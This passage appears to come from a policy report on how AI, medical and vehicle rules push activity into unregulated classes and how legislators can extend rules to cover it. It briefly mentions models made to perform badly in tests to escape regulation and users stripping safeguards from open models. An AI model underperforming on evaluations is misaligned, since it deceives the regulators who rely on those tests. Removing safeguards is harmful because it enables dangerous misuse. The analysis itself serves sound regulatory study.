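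Tesla's case is less clear. The company told Californian officials that the system it sold as Full Self-Driving was Level 2, and for several years ordinary customers used it on public roads without Tesla having to meet any of the permit duties. In January 2022 the department told Tesla it was reconsidering whether the permit rules should apply, after videos showed the system driving dangerously. Tesla certainly benefited from being outside the class. But a supervised system may be at Level 2 because it isn't good enough for Level 3, in which case the rule didn't cause any activity to move out of the class. Mercedes-Benz obtained Californian permission to sell a Level 3 system in 2023, so at least one carmaker thought the stricter class was worth entering.

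California's Department of Motor Vehicles eventually acted against Tesla's marketing under a law that applies regardless of the level of automation. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled customers.

Since June 2021, NHTSA, the federal regulator, has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or more automated ones, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. A company therefore can't avoid the order by keeping its cars at Level 2. The reporting requirements are lighter for that class, though, and NHTSA relaxed them further in 2025.

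The first results, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with more automated vehicles. These counts are weak evidence of which class is more dangerous, because there were far more Level 2 cars on the road, companies did not have to report how far each system had driven, and Teslas automatically send their maker data that many other cars don't. But without the order there would have been no national count for the class that California left out, and so no starting point for estimating *m*.

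### Medical software outside the FDA's rules

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. Another covers decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. To qualify for this second exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

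The second condition gives developers a reason to place a doctor between the software and the patient. Yew and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that companies can sometimes avoid device regulation this way. If the doctor really checks the software's reasoning, the hazard falls and the exclusion makes sense. But people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, and a busy doctor may approve whatever the software recommends. The value of *m* then depends on how the doctor works, which neither the FDA nor the developer can easily see.

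In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions, mostly relaxing it. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gave one specific answer as a device.

The wellness guidance now allows some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin, as long as the company offers the reading for general wellness and not for diagnosing or managing a disease. In July 2025 the FDA had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Under the new guidance, a similar feature could qualify as a wellness product. A product's class can therefore depend on what the company claims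 it is for, even when the sensor and the reading are the same.

The number of health products outside FDA review will probably rise after January 2026, but a product can now fall outside review without having changed, because the FDA revised its interpretation. Researchers measuring displacement have to allow for this, since counting such a product as avoidance would blame the company for the agency's decision. They would also have to start from app stores and hospital purchasing records, because no register of excluded software exists.

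### Lawful ways around the EU's AI Act

Yew and colleagues offer the most systematic account of how companies might respond to a broad AI law. They use "avoision" for conduct that falls between ordinary avoidance and illegal evasion. Such conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose and make financial sense. They sort it into three tiers by how much of the law would still apply to the company.

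In the top tier, the company tries to escape the EU's AI Act altogether by arguing that its product isn't an AI system or isn't on the European market. In the middle tier, the company accepts that it makes AI but claims an exemption, such as the one for scientific research or the one for open-source software. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. In the bottom tier, the company is fully covered by the Act but aims for a category with lighter rules. It might present a product for schools as a general-purpose model, keep a model below the compute threshold, or leave another firm with the role that carries most of the duties.

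Companies plausibly have a financial motive to look for a category with lower compliance costs. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or raise development costs by up to 17%. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue give companies a reason to stay within the letter of the law while they look.

Some of the suggested arguments look weak, though. One is that a system that only advises a person has no autonomy and so isn't an AI system. A court would probably reject this, because the Act requires only *some* independence from human involvement and its high-risk list includes tools that help people make decisions. Yew and colleagues also compare companies that make a model perform badly in tests with Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions only during official testing. Volkswagen's conduct was fraud, so it doesn't meet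 their own requirement that the conduct be lawful.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, and they rely mostly on precedents from other fields. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun when they published in June 2025, and the EU has since postponed them. Companies have had little reason to avoid duties that don't yet apply, so the lack of documented cases is almost no evidence of what companies will do once the duties apply.

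### Where AI users and developers could go

Companion chatbots resemble e-cigarettes more than mortgages because users can switch easily. Many are free, a new one takes a minute to install, and a general assistant can do much of what a companion app does. If a law covers only companion apps, *s* could be large, but where users go would matter even more. A teenager who moves to a large company's assistant may find better crisis protocols than before, so *m* could be below 1, while a small foreign app that ignores American law may have none. New York's 2026 law also covers most general chatbots, so switching to one usually wouldn't take users outside the law, but they could still move to a foreign app that ignores it.

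Frontier developers have less reason to shift to models the law leaves out. Publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a model on 10^26 operations, and making a less capable model to avoid the paperwork would lose them customers. Many models will still drop below the thresholds as training becomes more efficient, but developers would make those improvements anyway to save money, so most of that movement would be due to technology, as with online mortgage applications. It still leaves dangerous models uncovered, but lighter duties would not bring them back under the law.

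Users of frontier models may be a bigger concern than developers. If a covered model refuses a request, the user can try an openly released model and remove its safeguards. Users who do this are likely to be among the most dangerous, so even a small *s* could account for much of the harm. But the attempt is more likely to fail if the open model is much less capable.

The chatbot laws could soon provide better evidence, because nine states' laws take effect during 2027 and many other states have none. A researcher could borrow the mortgage study's design and measure how much time teenagers spend on companion apps, general assistants and small foreign services before and after each law takes effect, with states without a law as the comparison group. If use of the services the laws don't cover rose mainly in states with new laws, and soon after they took effect, the laws would be the likelier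 cause. A rise in all states at once would probably be due to fashion or better products. Companies that apply one state's rules nationwide would blur the comparison, so the researcher would also need to check what each product did in each state.

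## Tests for extending a rule, and ways to write extension into law

If teenagers leave companion apps for general assistants after a law takes effect, legislators still have to decide whether the law should follow them. The assistants may not have the same hazard, or the law's duties may make little sense for them. Five tests can help legislators decide whether a rule for class A should also cover class B:

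- Hazard: B can cause the same harm as A, by the same route.
- Substitution: users or developers can easily replace A with B.
- Fit: the duty makes sense for B.
- Cost: the benefit of covering B exceeds the cost.
- Enforcement: the regulator can find out who is in B and check what they do.

The route to the harm matters because most duties work by interrupting it. A crisis referral can interrupt a dangerous conversation, but it doesn't help someone whose job application a program has wrongly rejected. If B fails the hazard test, legislators should not extend the rule to it, no matter how many users switch to it.

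Substitution makes an extension more urgent but isn't required for one. Nobody can use tenant-screening software in place of hiring software, yet the same fairness rule may suit both. B may pass the tests of fit, cost and enforcement for one duty and fail them for another.

### Three pairs

| Test | From companion chatbots to general assistants | From frontier models to biological models | From driverless cars to driver assistance |
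|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Same, when someone uses the assistant as a confidant | Similar harm, mostly by a different route | Similar, but a driver is supposed to be watching |
| Substitution | Very easy | Hard | Easy for a developer that keeps a driver in the seat |
| Fit | Good for crisis referrals, worse for time limits | Good for incident reports, poor for tests of chatbots | Good for crash reports, poor for testing permits |
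| Cost | Low for referrals, uncertain for heavier duties | Low in total, but possibly high for a university | Low for crash reports |
| Enforcement | Feasible for large companies, hard for small foreign apps | Feasible before release, hard afterwards | Feasible, though companies' data vary |

Extending crisis-referral rules to general assistants passes all five tests, at least for large companies. Adam Raine's case involved ChatGPT, and a regulator can check for referrals by sending an assistant scripted messages. California's two-hour daily limit for children is harder to justify for an assistant used mainly for homework, because nobody has measured how often such assistants harm their users. New York's approach of banning particular features in conversations with minors suits these assistants better, since they can help with homework without claiming to have feelings.

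Biological models need a rule of their own. A chatbot might explain to a novice how to make a weapon, while a biological model might give an expert a new DNA sequence. Someone refused by a chatbot can't get the same explanation from Evo 2, which only completes DNA sequences. For the same reason, it makes little sense to test whether such a model refuses dangerous requests. Incident reporting could carry over from the frontier laws, but the tests before release would have to be different, and a state might have to pay for them if the developer is a university.

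In the driving example, driverless cars are the class with stricter rules. It would be unreasonable to impose California's testing permits and insurance requirement on every owner of a car with driver assistance. Those cars also need a way to make sure the driver is paying attention, which driverless cars don't need. Crash reporting makes sense for both classes, and federal regulators already require it for both.

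### Extending now or waiting to learn

Legislators often can't tell whether a rule suits B. They can extend it now, or wait *L* years and decide with better information. Let *h* be the yearly harm from B, *e* the share of that harm a suitable rule would avert, and *c* the yearly cost of the rule. Let *q* be the chance that the rule does not suit B, and *K* the cost of undoing the extension.

If the rule suits B, extending it now brings *L* extra years of net benefit, worth *L*(*eh* − *c*). If it doesn't, society pays *c* a year for *L* years and then *K* to undo the mistake. Legislators should therefore extend the rule now if

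(1 − *q*)*L*(*eh* − *c*) > *q*(*Lc* + *K*).

Suppose *h* = 50, *c* = 8 and *K* = 40, in millions of pounds, with *e* = 0.4 and *L* = 5 years. A suitable rule would avert harm worth 20 a year at an annual cost of 8, for a gain of 60 over five years. An unsuitable one would waste 40 over the same period and cost another 40 to undo. If *q* is 0.3, the expected gain is 42 and the expected loss is 24, so legislators should extend the rule now. If *q* is 0.5, the figures are 30 and 40, so they should wait.

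The two sides are equal when *q* = *L*(*eh* − *c*) / (*Leh* + *K*). The table gives this break-even value of *q* for different waits, first with the original cost of undoing the rule and then with a lower cost.

| Years of waiting (*L*) | Break-even *q* if *K* = 40 | Break-even *q* if *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 43% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 57% |
| 32 | 56% | 59% |

Waiting one year is attractive unless legislators are fairly sure the rule fits. Waiting 32 years, the median delay in the steam, medicine and chemical cases, is much harder to defend. *L* must include the time needed to pass a second law after the evidence arrives, so a delegated power shortens *L* and makes waiting easier to justify. Anything that makes a rule easier to undo strengthens the case for acting now.

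The formula assumes that an unsuitable rule averts no harm. If it averted even 10% of the harm in the example, the expected loss at *q* = 0.5 would fall from 40 to 27.5, and extending now would be the better choice. But an unsuitable rule could cause harm by driving users to something worse, which would favour waiting.

The formula also assumes that waiting settles the question. If legislators know no more after five years, they have given up the possible benefits and still face the same decision. The formula also leaves out harm that grows during the wait and harm that is irreversible, both of which favour acting sooner.

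Regulating a product can produce the missing evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this argument in 2016, when it extended tobacco rules to e-cigarettes before anyone had completed long-term studies of their effects. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Big Time Vapes v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020) that the agency thought e-cigarettes might harm the public and that regulation would let it "learn more about that potential". This is a good reason to extend reporting duties first. They cost relatively little, are easy to withdraw, and can show whether heavier duties would suit the new class.

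### The Commission's power to add high-risk uses

The European Commission can add a use to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, only if it belongs to one of the eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Article 7 of the Act requires the Commission to judge that risk by eleven criteria. Four concern the system's purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes and whether a person can override it. Another four concern how badly it could harm the people affected, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The other three are harm that has already occurred, the system's benefits and the protection that other EU laws provide.

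These criteria cover the hazard test thoroughly and part of the cost test. They don't include the cost of compliance, whether users could switch from a listed system to an unlisted one, or whether authorities could enforce the duties. The Commission also doesn't have to ask whether the existing high-risk duties would work for the new use.

The comparison with listed uses can exclude a system even when it falls within a listed area. In its first review of the list, the European Commission considered AI cameras that detect traffic offences. These fall under law enforcement, but the Commission judged them less risky than the listed police systems, mainly because traffic offences usually have milder consequences than crimes.

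*Article 112*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to repeat this review every year. The first review, published in May 2026, drew on 547 responses to a public consultation and 3,791 incidents dated January 2024 to May 2025 from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission examined about 30% of the incidents in detail and proposed no additions to Annex III.

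One member state had asked whether chatbots offering mental health support should count as high-risk. The Commission answered that most did not fit any of the listed uses. Some already came under other rules, such as medical device law or the bans on harmful manipulation, and the Commission wanted to see how well those rules worked. It decided to monitor these chatbots and AI companions for several years, particularly once the high-risk duties began.

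This is a real case of waiting to learn. Two months after the review appeared, the EU postponed those duties, so the evidence the Commission was waiting for will arrive at least sixteen months late.

The Commission might not be able to act alone, even with strong evidence. Companion chatbots don't clearly belong to any of the eight areas unless they try to recognise emotions, a use the list already covers. Adding an area takes legislation. The Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether new areas are needed, and after that it only has to report every four years.

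The review was more useful for finding a gap in the bans. The incident data and several consultation responses drew attention to AI-generated sexual images of real people, and the Commission concluded that the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover the systems that make them. By then the Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the amendment that would ban these systems, so the review probably did not cause the change. The incident data also came mostly from news reports, which are a poor guide to harms that victims don't notice, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software.

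Article 7 also makes some mistakes easier to undo. The Commission can remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and its removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. This lets the Commission remove a use that turns out to be harmless, though it may not be able to remove one that is dangerous but unsuited to the high-risk duties, because it could not easily show that the danger had gone.

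### The FDA's power over tobacco products

The FDA has used a power of this kind. It first tried to regulate tobacco under its authority over drugs, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not authorized it to do so. In 2009 Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which covered cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco from the start. The Act also let the government "deem" any other tobacco product to be subject to the same rules.

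The FDA proposed to use this power in April 2014 and received about 135,000 comments, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Finalizes Tobacco Products Rule* (2016). The final rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products* (FDA, May 2016), covered every remaining product that met the statutory definition, including e-cigarettes and cigars, but not accessories such as ashtrays. It applied even to products that did not exist yet, as Clissold pointed out in *FDA's Final Deeming Regulations Covers all "Tobacco Products"* (2016).

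The final rule came seven years after the Act, which is quick compared with medical devices but slow for a market changing so fast. The rule banned sales to people under 18 and required health warnings, but the most demanding duty, approval before sale, came later. The FDA first gave companies up to three years to apply for approval of products already on the market, then changed the deadlines several times. In 2017 it moved some of them to 2021 or 2022, but by 2020 it was warning companies to apply by 9 September that year. Before that deadline, surveys in 2019 found the highest levels of e-cigarette use ever recorded among young people.

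The approval duty also fit e-cigarettes poorly in one respect. Under the 2009 Act, a product is new if it was not on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007. Many cigarettes were on sale that day and could stay on the market without an application, but hardly any e-cigarettes were. Their makers had to file a full application, which the companies that sued the FDA said could cost from $180,000 to more than $2 million. An agency might have good reasons to demand evidence about a product that attracts children, but the 2007 date exempted many cigarettes while products that are probably less harmful to an adult smoker needed approval. Legislators who extend an AI rule should check its dates and exemptions as carefully as its main duties, because an exemption for models released before a law took effect could favour old models in the same way.

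The power covered only products that met the Act's definition of a tobacco product. When Puff Bar switched to synthetic nicotine, which fell outside that definition, the FDA needed Congress to change it.

### Clauses that cover equivalent products

A legislature can also write a rule that covers close copies of a regulated product without an agency having to decide. Congress did this with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, after underground chemists learned to evade the list of banned drugs by altering a drug slightly.

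Most courts read the Act as setting two conditions. A substance's chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a drug in one of the two strictest legal categories. The substance must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law treats a substance that meets both conditions as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption.

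The clause applies from the day a new drug appears, unlike Article 7 or the FDA's power. But prosecutors have to prove similarity in each case, often through chemists who disagree with one another. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one particular drug. Sellers of synthetic stimulants labelled them "not for human consumption" to avoid the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also have to prove the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or that it had the features that made it an analogue.

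Authorities have kept adding drugs to the lists even with the clause in place. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a family of fentanyl-related substances, defined by chemical structure, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. In practice, the clause covers the period before a new drug is listed.

A clause that legislators removed from California's SB 1047 would have extended the bill's rules to models that perform like those above its compute threshold. Such a clause would be clearer if it named the tests and how close the scores must be. For example, a model could count as equivalent if it scored within five percentage points of the weakest covered model on a published set of tests. Since a developer can't know the score before training, the clause would suit duties that begin at release, such as incident reporting, better than duties that apply during training.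 A developer might also make a model score badly on purpose, so the regulator would need the power to repeat the tests.

### Timetables, reviews and expiry dates

A law can list the classes it will cover and the date on which each comes under its rules, as REACH did for existing chemicals. Supporters of an extension then don't need to win a second vote, and opponents need a majority to stop it. Opponents sometimes get one, as when the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

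A frontier law could also lower its compute threshold on fixed dates. If California divided its threshold by three each year from 2027, the threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year over the same period, the 2029 threshold would be about eleven times too high. A law that sets a timetable should therefore also give someone the power to correct it.

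A mandatory review ensures that somebody considers the rule's scope, but not that anyone changes it. Legislators could strengthen it by requiring the regulator to decide on each candidate class by a certain date and publish its reasons. They could also provide that the rule will cover a class from that date unless the regulator finds that the class fails one of the five tests. This default would suit cheap duties such as incident reporting, but an expensive duty should not take effect just because a busy regulator failed to finish its assessment.

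Expiry dates make a mistaken extension easier to undo. In the example with a 50% chance of a poor fit, cutting *K* from 40 to 10 reduces the expected loss to 25, below the expected gain of 30, which favours extending now. But an expiry date can also end a good rule. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, ten years after it was passed, because Congress did not renew it. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the National Institute of Justice that year, found it too early to judge its effect on gun crime, partly because the ban had exempted millions of weapons and magazines already in circulation.

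A legislature can also keep postponing an expiry date. The bar on safety regulations for human spaceflight was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, and in 2024 moved the date to January 2028. A legislature that says it will wait five years to learn may likewise extend the wait.

For an AI rule, it would make sense for only the extension to the new class to expire, so that a mistake about general assistants would not end protection for users of companion apps. The expiry date should fall at least a year or two after the first useful data are due. If companies filed their first reports in July 2027 and the extension expired that December, legislators would have to vote on renewing it before they had learned much.

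### Legal certainty and unchecked discretion

These tools all raise an objection about who decides a law's scope. A company may build a product that falls outside the rules, and an official may then extend the rules to cover it. Critics add that voters can remove a legislator but not an agency's staff. In a petition to the Supreme Court, Big Time Vapes (2020), a small maker and seller of e-cigarette liquids, argued that Congress had given the FDA unlimited discretion over which tobacco products to regulate. It also accused the agency of saying the same in an earlier case and then changing its position.

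American courts have largely rejected the constitutional version of this argument. They ask whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and in 2020 the Fifth Circuit described that requirement as undemanding. The court upheld the agency's power to add products because Congress had defined tobacco products, explained its aims and chosen the first four products itself. Several Supreme Court justices had shown interest in a stricter test, but the older one still applies. The Fifth Circuit applied its 2020 decision again in *VDX Distro v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a case about menthol e-cigarettes.

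The company in that case also argued that the standard for approval, whether a product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", was too vague. The court replied that the law prohibits selling an e-cigarette without approval, which any company can understand, and that the standard itself prohibits nothing.

This is a good legal answer, but it doesn't help a company predict whether it will get approval. The FDA had spared menthol cartridges in its 2020 enforcement policy partly because fewer young people used them. By October 2022 it had studied the evidence further and decided to hold menthol products to the same standard as other flavours. An agency should be able to learn from evidence, but a company that had invested in menthol products in the meantime had some reason to complain.

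The better reply is that legislators can limit the discretion in advance, as the EU did with Article 7 of its AI Act. Besides the limits set by the eight areas and eleven criteria, an addition takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke the power at any time.

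Such limits make the law more predictable for companies, but they also restrict what it can cover. Most companion chatbots probably fall outside the eight areas, so the Commission couldn't add them. A wider power with a longer notice period might be a better compromise for AI, because companies can adapt to a new duty with a year's warning.

The objection is most convincing against equivalence clauses in criminal law, where a seller may learn only at trial that a product was covered. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by using civil penalties and letting developers ask the regulator for a binding answer before release. Leaving all of these tools out of a law doesn't necessarily give companies more certainty. The FDA's attempts to regulate tobacco as a drug and laboratory tests as devices each left an industry waiting for a court to interpret an old definition.
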